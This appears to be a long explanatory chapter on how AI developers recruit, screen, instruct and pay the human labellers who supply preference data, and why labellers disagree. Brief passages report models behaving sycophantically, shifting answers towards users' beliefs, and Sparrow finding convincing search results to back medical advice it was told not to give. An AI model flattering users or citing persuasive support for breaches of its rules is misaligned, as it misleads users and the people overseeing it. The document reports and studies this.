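One compromise is to separate the choice that keeps a conversation going from the label that trains the model. The woman could pick a reply immediately, then judge the same pair the next day, after reading the box. Some people would never come back, and those who did might be unusually conscientious. Developers also want labels on answers from a recent version of the model, but Anthropic updated its models about once a week during the last phase of its project, so a day's delay would have been acceptable.

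Writing the right answer in advance, as in *Self-Instruct*, stops a fluent reply from swaying the grader. This works for a programming task, but it fails for the woman with flu because her target answer would have been that the powder is safe.

Evidence might help her more. Sparrow's raters could see a web passage beside some of the replies, so they could check a claim without doing their own research. A passage about the ingredients of flu powders would help both the woman and the stranger. It could also mislead them. Glaese and colleagues report that Sparrow often found convincing search results to support its replies on medical subjects, and they suspect this is one reason why training did not reduce its breaches of the rule against medical advice.

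A second judge could look for sycophancy specifically. In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people, including two of the paper's authors, independently judged whether the user in each of 48 exchanges had given a cue, whether the model had shifted towards it, and whether the answer had got worse as a result. On the final verdict, pairs of judges agreed 86 per cent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67. Alpha was lowest, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue. The prompt's writer could help with that question, which suggests asking the writer what they believed and asking somebody else whether the reply was right.

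Sending every comparison to a pharmacist would be expensive, so a model could select the suspicious ones. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to score replies for sycophancy from 1 to 5, and two of the researchers rated 100 examples by hand as a check. The researchers then used the models to score the last batch of Anthropic's helpfulness data. A developer could use such scores to decide which labels an expert should check, provided that the scoring model doesn't favour agreeable answers as the users do.

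Improving the labelling guidelines is cheaper than having prompt writers judge the answers. *Beacon* (2025), a test for sycophancy, told its labellers to reward careful, evidence-based reasoning above polish and tone. That might stop a labeller who didn't write the prompt from choosing an answer for its warmth, but it can't help one who sincerely believes a wrong answer is correct.

The pharmacist could also write the prompt herself, posing as a customer who thinks the powder is safe, much as Anthropic's workers pretended to believe that machine screws go with pasta. She would know what the message was meant to test and which reply was right, and she would have no mistaken belief to defend. But her prompts would cover only the mistakes pharmacists already know about, so a developer would still need real users to discover the others.

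## How are contracted labellers recruited, tested and instructed?

Developers need labels on subjects as varied as poems, tax questions and family quarrels. They usually get them from contracted labellers, who are paid by the developer or a data vendor, mostly as independent contractors. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Before these labellers start comparing answers, someone has to decide who is qualified to judge them.

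In 2022, OpenAI gave an unusually full account of how it chose labellers for InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Labellers on its earlier projects had mostly compared summaries, whereas the new prompts covered a much wider range of tasks and sometimes touched on controversial subjects. The researchers wanted people who would notice harmful answers and be alert to the preferences of different groups, so they gave candidates a four-part screening test.

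### OpenAI's screening test

In the first part, candidates flagged sensitive material in a set of prompts and answers. Some of these could provoke strong negative feelings because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. The researchers had put together and labelled the set themselves, and they measured how often each candidate's flags matched their own labels.

Candidates then ranked several answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the rankings with their own. In the third part, a writing test, candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.

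In the last part, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so they asked about knowledge instead to build a team that could recognise offensive material on many subjects. They do not describe any check on whether candidates' claims about themselves were true.

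The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement on the flags and the rankings, and an average writing score of 6 out of 7. These were soft limits, and they made the final choice subjectively, but without seeing candidates' names.

The standard for rankings was demanding. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, two researchers agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the standard because the tasks were different, but a candidate could apparently fall short by disagreeing with the researchers about as often as the researchers disagreed with each other.

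### What an agreement test removes

Testing labellers for agreement with the researchers is a sensible way to find careless people, but it can also exclude careful people who hold a different view. Someone who clicks at random between two answers will match the researchers about half the time, and so will usually fall short of a 75 per cent threshold.

Suppose that 100 careful applicants judge 100 comparisons, and all of them agree with the researchers on 70. The other 30 resemble the question about the estranged sister, and on these the researchers always prefer the answer that urges contact. Half the applicants also prefer that answer every time, so they score 100 per cent. The other half always prefer the answer that advises waiting, so they score 70 per cent and the threshold removes them all.

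Before the test, two applicants drawn at random would agree about 85 per cent of the time. Afterwards, any two of the remaining applicants agree every time. The labels have become more consistent, although none of the applicants was careless. Applicants were evenly split on the 30 disputed comparisons, but those who remain are unanimous, so the reward model will learn a strong preference for ringing the sister instead of no preference. A developer who sees only the high agreement rate may conclude that the disputed comparisons were easy.

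A developer can reduce this effect by screening candidates on questions with settled answers, such as whether a summary invents a fact. It could also ask candidates who fail the screening to explain their choices. This would help distinguish the person who advised waiting, who will have a reason, from someone who clicked at random.

It is unclear how strong the effect was at OpenAI, and the published figures suggest the opposite. The screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain it. The groups may have judged different material, or the search for people with varied knowledge may have made the screened group more likely to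 disagree.

The researchers had hired the second group to find out whether InstructGPT had merely learned the preferences of the people who trained it. Its members had supplied no training data, yet they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labellers in their training data.

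The labellers' personal quirks therefore seem to have mattered little. But all five groups had passed the same screening, and the newcomers came from the same vendors. Neither check included the customers who had written the prompts, or anyone else outside this labour market.

A voluntary survey, answered by 19 of the labellers, gives some idea of who they were. The percentages for nationality correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Seventeen of the 19 had a degree, and about three-quarters were under 35. Anthropic was training a similar assistant by similar methods that year, but its workers all lived in the United States.

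### From guidelines to a verdict

Labellers who passed OpenAI's test received written guidelines, which the researchers kept revising as they gave feedback and found passages that confused people. The researchers also replaced a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because labellers could only speculate about how a customer would use the answer. The new questions were narrower, such as whether the answer contained violence or insulted a protected group.

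The version of the instructions for the final evaluation described good answers as helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful answer, for example, should not assume that "football" means the American game. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer should correct the mistake instead of saying that the reason is unclear.

These aims can conflict. In this version, truth and harmlessness usually took priority over helpfulness. Labellers could prefer the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a "high stakes" area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

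Two labellers could follow the rule faithfully and still disagree about the brother's prompt, because each would have to decide whether advice about an estranged sister counts as therapy. If it does, a frank answer that might hurt him can't be ranked first for being more useful, but otherwise it might be.

For borderline cases, the guidelines told labellers to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This test works well for a question about a broken kettle but is strange for one about a family quarrel, where good advice may be unwelcome and a polite assistant might avoid giving any. Chalkidis objects that developers often describe narrow, service-oriented objectives as universal human values, and this instruction is a fair example of what he means.

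More elaborate instructions can make labels easier to interpret. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. Contractors received a video and a detailed document explaining how to compare two answers. They read each answer and its references in turn, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked which claims had support. They then compared the two answers on several qualities and gave an overall verdict. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, whereas the contractors who judged robot clips in 2017 needed a few seconds.

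Contractors counted a claim as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference backed it up, and they did not have to investigate the facts themselves. This made the job manageable, but an error in a respectable source could pass. For most of the project, the researchers required contractors to complete the intermediate steps in only a tenth of comparisons. They trained the reward model only on the final verdict and treated "better" and "much better" as the same.

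They also worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers want, so they hired new contractors, with only brief instructions, to compare the model's answers with the most popular answers on Reddit. These contractors preferred the model's answers 69 per cent of the time. In a separate comparison using the detailed criteria, labellers preferred the model's answers to ones written by the project's own contractors 56 per cent of the time.

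Nakano and colleagues considered the second result more meaningful, partly because nobody can be sure which criteria a person used when the instructions are brief. That is reasonable for researchers who want to understand a result. But a company that wants to know what untrained readers like would have more reason to use the brief instructions, since few of its users will check an answer claim by claim.

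### Five people or a large workforce

Candidates for the WebGPT project did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Ten contractors from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data, and 46 from the vendor Surge AI supplied the rest. The five most productive contractors supplied about half of all the data.

The project collected about 21,500 comparisons, which took ten minutes each. It also collected about 6,200 demonstrations, in which a person spent 15 minutes using the browser to answer a question. Five people did half of this work, which comes to roughly 500 hours per person, or three months full-time.

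The researchers judged about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller. Labellers agreed with the researchers 74 per cent of the time and with one another 73 per cent of the time. If one person called a tie and the other chose an answer, the researchers counted this as half an agreement. These rates are little help in judging how the leading five differed from the other 51. If one of the five tended to favour long answers, this would have affected thousands of training labels, even though the agreement check gave every labeller equal weight.

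Ouyang and colleagues kept the InstructGPT labelling team small because researchers can talk more closely with a few contractors who work full time. Regular contact helps labellers with hard cases, and experience presumably makes them faster and more consistent. But relying on a small team also gives a few people, unknown to users, a large say in how a model behaves.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than 60 times as many as the WebGPT project. Each labeller wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The two answers usually came from different versions of the model. Labellers worked on helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each.

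Candidates for Meta's labelling work took four tests:

1. A timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing lasted 50 minutes.
2. A set of 42 questions covered sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, and included two pieces of writing. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 per cent of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing.
3. Candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already answered. They passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26.
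4. Candidates wrote answers to at least six of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff assessed whether the work was good enough to use.

To pass the third test, labellers had to match Meta's answers on at least 27 of 31 questions, or 87 per cent, a higher threshold than OpenAI's 75 per cent. Meta's questions may have been easier, so its labellers were not necessarily closer to the developer's views. But both companies selected labellers who agreed with them, and Meta's went on to make well over a million comparisons, so any preference that the test selected for would have affected a large amount of data.

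Meta collected the labels in weekly batches because Llama 2's answers changed as it improved. A reward model trained only on the old answers could quickly become inaccurate, so each round of training needed new labels on answers from the latest versions.

The strength ratings help to show how useful each label was. In a test on helpfulness data, Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the labellers' choice 81 per cent of the time when they had called an answer "significantly better". When they had called it "negligibly better" or were unsure, the figure was 55 per cent, little better than chance. Meta also used the ratings in training, by subtracting a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores before calculating the penalty for each label. The margin was larger for stronger preferences, so an answer that a labeller strongly preferred had to score well above its rival to keep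 the penalty low.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's labellers still ranked answers much as they had a year earlier, but could now also improve the one they preferred. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers: the edited one, the chosen one and the rejected one. This work requires labellers to be able to write better answers as well as recognise them.

### Buying labels from a vendor

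A company that wants this kind of data today will probably buy it. Lambert, who describes the process from the buyer's side, says the first difficulty is finding a vendor with workers available. Vendors give priority to large budgets and famous customers, so a newcomer may have to wait. Mathematics and programming work is in such demand that buyers have to book it weeks in advance. Vendors often offer discounts on the first batches.

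Buyer and vendor then agree on guidelines, usually a long document that sets priorities and covers awkward cases. The vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. Lambert prices a small contract of this type at around $500,000. Much larger contracts may follow a different timetable.

The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks on calibration, narrowing down what they want and how to get it. The buyer expects to discard more of these early labels than later ones because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should be visibly improving the model.

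This timetable is hard on a team that isn't ready. Labellers need to judge answers from a current version of the model, so the buyer must be able to train on one batch and supply a better model for the next. If training goes badly, the vendor keeps delivering labels, and the buyer pays for judgments of answers from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model uses, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business.

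Buying labels through a vendor also puts another organisation between the researchers and the labellers. At OpenAI in 2022, a contractor who was unsure about a case could ask the people who had written the guidelines. A vendor's managers may instead answer from their own reading of the guidelines. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when its researchers learned only after training that the vendor's labellers had been rewarding copied sentences. Weekly batches give a buyer more chances to catch such a misunderstanding, if someone reads the labels closely.

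Lambert reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Some have advertised companies as customers without ever having worked for them.

### Hiring specialists

As models improve, fewer people can find faults in their answers. Almost anyone can see that a chatbot has ignored a question, but it may take a lawyer to spot a subtle error in a contract. Lambert writes that developers now also use people to write prompts for training and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

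In 2026, the news site Bianet described how vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit programmers, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. These workers write complex prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its answers for quality and accuracy. A lawyer who writes a question about a lease and grades the reply knows what the question is meant to test.

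A lawyer's training helps most when the question has a right answer, such as whether a man has grounds to contest his father's will. A panel of lawyers may be no better than the earlier contractors at judging whether he should ring his sister.

According to Bianet, the entrance test now includes a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses the technical depth of applicants' answers and how they speak, including their hesitations and words per minute. Its designers intend it to use pace and pronunciation to judge how logically applicants think. Mercor claims to accept only 1 or 2 per cent of applicants. People with doctorates have complained on Reddit that they were rejected and could see no pattern in who was accepted.

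A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality, since a company that chose people at random could have the same rate. Bianet's account does not show whether people who pass the interview give better labels than people who fail. OpenAI and Meta had at least asked candidates to do a sample of the work. An interview that rewards fluent speech could exclude careful judges who stammer or who read English better than they speak it.

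Even with good guidelines, qualified specialists have to guess what a rule means if nobody will explain it. A communications specialist who had worked on a project for a leading AI laboratory told Bianet that team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and that some had asked workers not to message them. This is one anonymous account, and Bianet also reports that the Russian company Yandex, which pays its specialists less, is known for strong team leaders.

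Researchers still use agreement tests even for questions of value. *D2VBench* (2026) tests how models handle everyday dilemmas in which values conflict, and its labels are used for evaluation, not training. The researchers required labellers to hold at least a master's degree, preferably in language processing or a related field, and to score 85 out of 100 in a closed-book exam. Candidates then labelled 50 examples and had to reach a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 against the reference answers. With two equally common options, that would mean matching more than 87.5 per cent of the reference answers.

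The researchers also wanted people with "no obvious value biases". When reasonable people disagree about a dilemma, somebody must decide which views count as biases, and whoever wrote the reference answers has largely made that decision. Candidates who fell short in training could practise until they were consistent enough. The practice probably teaches them the definitions, and it may also teach them to set aside their own view of the dilemma.

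### What developers reveal

Outsiders can examine these choices only when a developer publishes them. Chalkidis searched developers' public documents for answers to ten questions, including one on how they hire, select and prepare labellers. His survey, last updated in September 2025, includes GPT-5 and Claude 4. He found that developers are fairly open about the form of the task, such as whether labellers compare answers or rate them, but much less open about the labellers themselves.

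OpenAI's fullest account of how it recruits and screens labellers is still the one it gave for InstructGPT. Chalkidis found no further information on either for GPT-4 and its successors up to GPT-5. According to Anthropic's documents on Claude 3 and Claude 4, several "data work platforms" hire and manage the workers, who choose between answers and try to provoke harmful ones. Chalkidis found neither the size of the workforce nor a description of an entrance test in those documents, although Anthropic had published a survey of its workers in 2022.

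Google reported that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity in "certain" data projects for Gemini, but Chalkidis could not tell whether these included preference labels. He also found nothing specific about how the company screens or trains labellers. Meta's description of its four tests is more useful, but it omits how many people passed, which countries they lived in and which vendors found them.

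Even published details are easy to misread. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, 53 per cent gave their *ethnicity* as South-East Asian. Chalkidis reports this figure as the share of all InstructGPT's labellers who were based in South-East Asia. OpenAI's customers wrote about four-fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model, and contractors wrote the rest and ranked the answers. Chalkidis takes a table of prompts to mean that the customers supplied preference labels.

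Some of the secrecy has a commercial motive, because preference data is expensive and a competitor could train on it. Vendors' standard contracts also often prevent buyers from releasing what they make with the data. But a developer can describe its labellers without releasing their labels. OpenAI's account of its screening test, guidelines and survey takes up a few pages of an appendix and does not identify any contractors.

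## Under what conditions do contracted labellers work?

Many labellers know little about the developer whose model they help train, and the public knows little about these workers. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes job advertisements that give a project a nickname and don't name the client. Workers often have to sign a confidentiality agreement when they accept a task. A labeller could spend a month comparing answers about family quarrels without learning which company's chatbot they are for.

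### From the developer to the labeller

The developer decides how much to spend, when it needs the labels and what the guidelines should reward. It then orders the labels from a vendor such as Scale AI, which recruits people through a platform, a website that hands out tasks. Scale's platform for judging chatbot answers is called Outlier. The platform publishes the pay rate, enforces the time limit and controls who can log in. The labeller can accept or decline a task on those terms.

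Arends (2026) reports in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that some data-work contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. She cites the Dutch research group SOMO, which found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work.

A developer can change labellers' working conditions without employing them. The communications specialist who told Bianet about unanswered questions on guidelines also said that, soon after she joined her project, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers got no pay for tasks that ran over. She said the workforce tripled at the same time, and she suspected the aim was to have so many people competing for tasks that no task was ever left waiting.

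News reports often use "data work" for three different jobs: preference labelling, image annotation (marking objects in pictures or video) and content moderation (removing harmful posts from a social network). Pay and conditions in one job may be a poor guide to the others. In April 2026, for example, the outsourcing company Sama announced that it would make more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi redundant after Meta ended a contract. Their work included annotation for Meta's camera glasses. One of them told Arends that she earned about $230 a month before tax, but she was a Sama employee on a night shift, so we can't infer from her wage what a freelancer earns for comparing chatbot answers.

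The same caution applies to the best-known research on these workers. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela. Posada began the research during the Covid-19 pandemic, before chatbots created much demand for preference labels. One family he studied marked cars and streets in pictures. Some Venezuelans earned as little as 50 cents an hour, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026).

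Posada argues that newer platforms have kept the terms of older ones. Outlier's conditions let it close an account "immediately without prior notice for any reason", and he found the same wording in the 2021 conditions of Remotasks, another Scale platform, which supplied much of the earlier annotation work. If he is right, a doctor who ranks chatbot answers today is paid more than the Venezuelan annotators were but has no more job security.

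### Advertised rates and actual earnings

In an essay for the magazine *Rest of World*, which Infobae summarised in November 2026, Posada lists some of Outlier's advertised rates. Doctors in the United States could earn up to $180 an hour. The top rate was $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

The highest of these rates is 24 times the lowest, but they are for different work, although Cook describes the work as the same in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*. Outlier asks cardiologists to invent complicated heart cases and check reports written by a model, which few Tagalog speakers could do. Finding out how much of the gap is due to location alone would require comparing what the platform offers equally qualified cardiologists in Boston and Manila. Scale says that location affects its rates, along with skills and the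 details of the project.

Advertised rates also leave out unpaid time. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier workers in five countries said they got little or no pay for training and meetings. Counting unpaid hours, one worker in Portugal estimated that she earned around $4 an hour, and one in the United States estimated less than $5. Two workers' estimates of their own earnings show that such low rates are possible, but not how common they are.

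Labellers can earn less than the advertised hourly rate. Suppose a platform offers $20 an hour and allows 30 minutes for each comparison, so it pays $10 per comparison. A labeller spends ten unpaid hours in training, then works for 30 hours. She checks facts and takes 40 minutes over each comparison, so she finishes 45 and earns $450. Over the full 40 hours, that is $11.25 an hour. If she skipped the checks and took 30 minutes over each comparison, she would finish 60 and earn $600, or $15 an hour. If the platform paid nothing for comparisons that ran over 30 minutes, she would earn nothing for her careful work.

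Workers may not be paid for work they complete. Outlier can withhold payment while it investigates a task, and can keep "some or all amounts accrued" if it decides that a worker broke the rules. Another platform, Hive, required earnings of $5 a week before it would pay out, and the family in Posada's research fell below that after their best-paid task disappeared in early 2021.

People still have good reasons to take this work. Bianet's communications specialist turned to it when her main client's budget shrank, and at first she felt "a certain thrill" as she watched her earnings rise on the screen. Others label in the evenings after a full-time job. One woman in Posada's essay had a health condition that kept her at home during the pandemic, and she feared losing her only income. She greatly valued being able to work from home, but her dependence on the platform made it hard to refuse its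 terms.

How flexible the work is depends on the supply of tasks. Thomas Le Bonniec, who spent two years studying Outlier for the Paris research group DiPLab, says people work when the platform has tasks for them, not when they choose. Evening labelling suits people with a salary, who can ignore an empty queue, much better than people who need to earn their rent by a set date.

### Contractors or employees?

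Labellers in California who work as independent contractors have no right to the minimum wage, overtime pay, breaks or repayment of their expenses. But state law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove the three parts of the ABC test: the worker is free from the company's control, does work outside the company's usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work.

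Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, relied on this test when he sued Scale in December 2024. He alleges that Scale promised him at least $25 an hour and paid him only a fraction of that. He also alleges that software took screenshots of workers' computers and that Scale cut their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. The firm thinks Scale would have struggled to pass the test, partly because labelled data is the company's main product.

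No court has decided whether the firm is right, because the parties settled. Scale and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million but deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were contractors. Up to $4.2 million could go to lawyers' fees. After other costs, the rest would go to people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval and held a final hearing on 30 October 2026, but by 17 November the judge had not ruled.

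McKinney's lawyers brought a similar case in May 2025 against Surge AI, the vendor that supplied most of the contractors for OpenAI's WebGPT project. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers*, the plaintiff alleges that Surge made him do unpaid training and set time limits that were almost impossible to meet, then docked his pay for missing them. Surge did not respond to the newspaper.

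Professionals have made similar claims. *White v. Mercor*, filed in a federal court in Texas in May 2026, alleges that the vendor Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people, including lawyers, doctors and engineers. The suit claims that Mercor set their rates, controlled their hours, watched their screens and deducted time before paying them. Mercor wants individual arbitration, in which each worker would have to bring a separate claim in private. The court ruled on that request on 12 November 2026, but the text of the ruling was not public as of 16 November.

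Some complaints are about the material itself. In a separate suit against Scale, reported in *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure*, six contractors say they suffered psychological harm from prompts and images about subjects such as suicide and sexual predation. Somebody has to judge a model's answers on these subjects to make it safe, so a developer can't just remove these tasks from the queue. But it can warn labellers in advance, let them refuse and pay for support.

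### Monitoring and European law

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale with data-protection authorities in Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work on Outlier and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the recording could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to another company, Persona, and noyb says these checks recur without explanation.

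Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it discloses its practices, obtains workers' consent, and uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people accurately. It adds that a separate tool, which workers choose to switch on, records screens on certain projects.

SocialMag's *IA : cinq plaintes en Europe visent la surveillance des travailleurs d’Outlier* notes that the technical evidence comes from particular work sessions, not an audit of every account. Even if the trackers work as noyb describes, the authorities must still decide whether Scale had a legal basis for them. Consent may be hard to rely on if refusing means losing the work. According to taz's *Beschwerde von Datenschutz-NGOs*, the authorities will probably take at least several months.

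Companies that hold so much information about workers also risk exposing it. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports at least seven class actions after a breach at Mercor. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes their claims.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law. When the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, national law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Countries apply their own definitions of employment, so the same Outlier worker might count as an employee in one country and a freelancer in another.

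Other parts of the directive protect genuine freelancers too. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor them and affect their pay. A human must make any decision to close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also explain any refusal to pay. These rights would probably make it hard for a platform to enforce a clause like Outlier's, which lets the company close accounts for any reason and without notice.

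### What labellers' organisations ask for

Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers' Association in Kenya, told Arends that people who worked directly for Meta would get good pay and protection from harm. She also says that big technology companies follow labour law in countries that take it seriously, but that Kenya has little for them to follow. Kings Korodi, a co-founder of Techworker Community Africa, wants regulation of the industry but thinks the government holds back because it hopes to attract outsourcing companies. He also objects to software that assigns tasks based on workers' accuracy and productivity.

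Direct employment would make the developer responsible for pay and safety, but the Nairobi redundancies suggest that being an employee is not enough protection when the employer depends on one large customer. Direct employment might also end the arrangement that suits people who label for a few hours a week. Better pay and notice for contractors would help both groups. Cook reports that AI companies and outsourcing firms agreed in principle at a 2024 meeting that pay should improve, though no workers were present when the meeting discussed workers' representation.

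### Do the conditions change the labels?

The case for better conditions holds whatever their effect on the data, but developers have a further reason to care about them if hurried or badly paid labellers make different choices.

Le Bonniec says workers told him that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even without sleep or breaks, that allows just over seven minutes per task. A careful comparison in OpenAI's WebGPT project took ten minutes on average, so a labeller doing those comparisons at the bonus pace would have had to skip some of the reading. Outlier's tasks may have been much shorter.

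A rushed labeller might do badly on the question about flu powder and paracetamol. Someone who doesn't know the answer needs a few minutes to look up the ingredients, and without that time may choose the more reassuring reply. Extra time might make less difference on the question about the estranged sister, because there is nothing to look up.

In a related claim, McKinney's complaint alleges that Scale gave workers too little time to draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). The allegation comes from someone who was suing over pay, and it concerns written answers, not choices between two answers.

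Working fast doesn't always make labels worse, at least by the developer's own standard. The labellers on OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project had to work fast, and their labels still agreed well with those of the company's researchers. But they could ask the researchers for help, and speed may do more harm where nobody explains the guidelines.

Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, measured how pay affects other kinds of online work. They offered people on Amazon Mechanical Turk different rates for sorting traffic-camera pictures and solving word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more work, but the work was no more accurate. People did better work for less money when they were paid for each finished puzzle rather than for each word. A developer that wants better labels may therefore gain more by changing what it pays for than by raising the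 rate. But these tasks had right answers and took little skill, so the results may not apply to labelling that needs expert judgement, such as lawyers assessing advice about a lease.

Labellers under time pressure can also pass the work to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They estimated from the text and the workers' keystrokes that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. The experiment was small and involved a writing task. Labellers who choose between two replies may be less tempted to use a chatbot, because choosing takes less effort than writing a summary, but their choices also leave no text to examine for signs of one.

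If labellers often consulted chatbots, the developer would be paying for human judgment and unknowingly getting AI feedback. The usual quality check, which measures how often labellers agree, could make this worse because two labellers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree. A vendor that drops people for disagreeing would keep them and lose someone who had read both replies. Keystroke records could help to catch them, but noyb objects to collecting such data. A developer could instead give labellers enough time and pay them for it, which would at least weaken the motive to use a chatbot.

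A randomised experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would give the same comparisons to several groups of labellers, with different time limits and methods of payment, and include some questions with settled answers. If short limits lowered accuracy on the settled questions, hurry would be adding mistakes. If they also led labellers to choose shorter or warmer replies on questions of opinion, some of the preferences the reward model learned would come from the time limit.

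Working conditions can also affect who gives the labels. Pay rates differ by country, so an account registered in a richer one is worth money. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, including Outlier accounts. The buyer works under the name of the person who passed the checks. Scale cites fraud prevention as a reason for verifying identities, and this trade is an example of such fraud. The buyer may judge answers well, but a developer that asked for labels from Germany could be training its model on the preferences of someone who has never been there.

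## Do different people prefer different answers?

Someone who labels through a borrowed German account distorts the data only if she chooses differently from the Germans she replaces. In most of the projects described so far, two people who judged the same answers chose differently about a quarter to a third of the time. But people disagree for at least four reasons, and recruiting a wider range of labellers addresses only some of them.

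### Four reasons to disagree

Two labellers may prefer different answers because they hold different values. One may think a man should ring his estranged sister because families ought to stay together, while the other thinks he owes nothing to someone who cut him off. Each would probably make the same choice if a researcher asked again a month later, or changed the question from "Which answer is better?" to "Which advice should he follow?"

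Labellers may also disagree because they know different things. On the question about flu powder, a labeller who knows the ingredients will pick the warning, while one who doesn't may pick the reassuring reply. Repeating or rewording the question would not remove this disagreement either, so a researcher could mistake it for a clash of values. To check, the researcher can show both labellers the list of ingredients. If they then agree, they differed in knowledge rather than values.

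Information doesn't always help people choose accurate answers, though. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, checked the facts in 50 chatbot conversations. Twelve replies made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Users twice picked the option with the most errors. One user, an expert on Italian comics, challenged a model until it made something up. Another asked whether Covid vaccines were safe and took the accurate replies for propaganda, so a list of sources might not have changed their mind.

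Labellers who share the same values and knowledge can still disagree because they interpret the guidelines differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Repeating the question would not reveal this, because each labeller would apply the same reading consistently, but rewording it might. If labellers disagree about which reply to the brother is more helpful, but agree about which is kinder and which is more practical, the disagreement comes from the word "helpful".

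Inattention is easier to detect. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations from 123 raters and discarded the work of 19, including people who gave every conversation the same label or finished suspiciously fast. Repeating a question also exposes guessing, because someone who guesses between two answers will contradict herself half the time. If 10 labellers in 100 change their answer when the question is repeated, and attentive labellers never do, about 20 were guessing. Swapping the positions of the answers catches people who always click the left-hand one, whom repetition alone would miss.

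### How far rankings moved in PRISM

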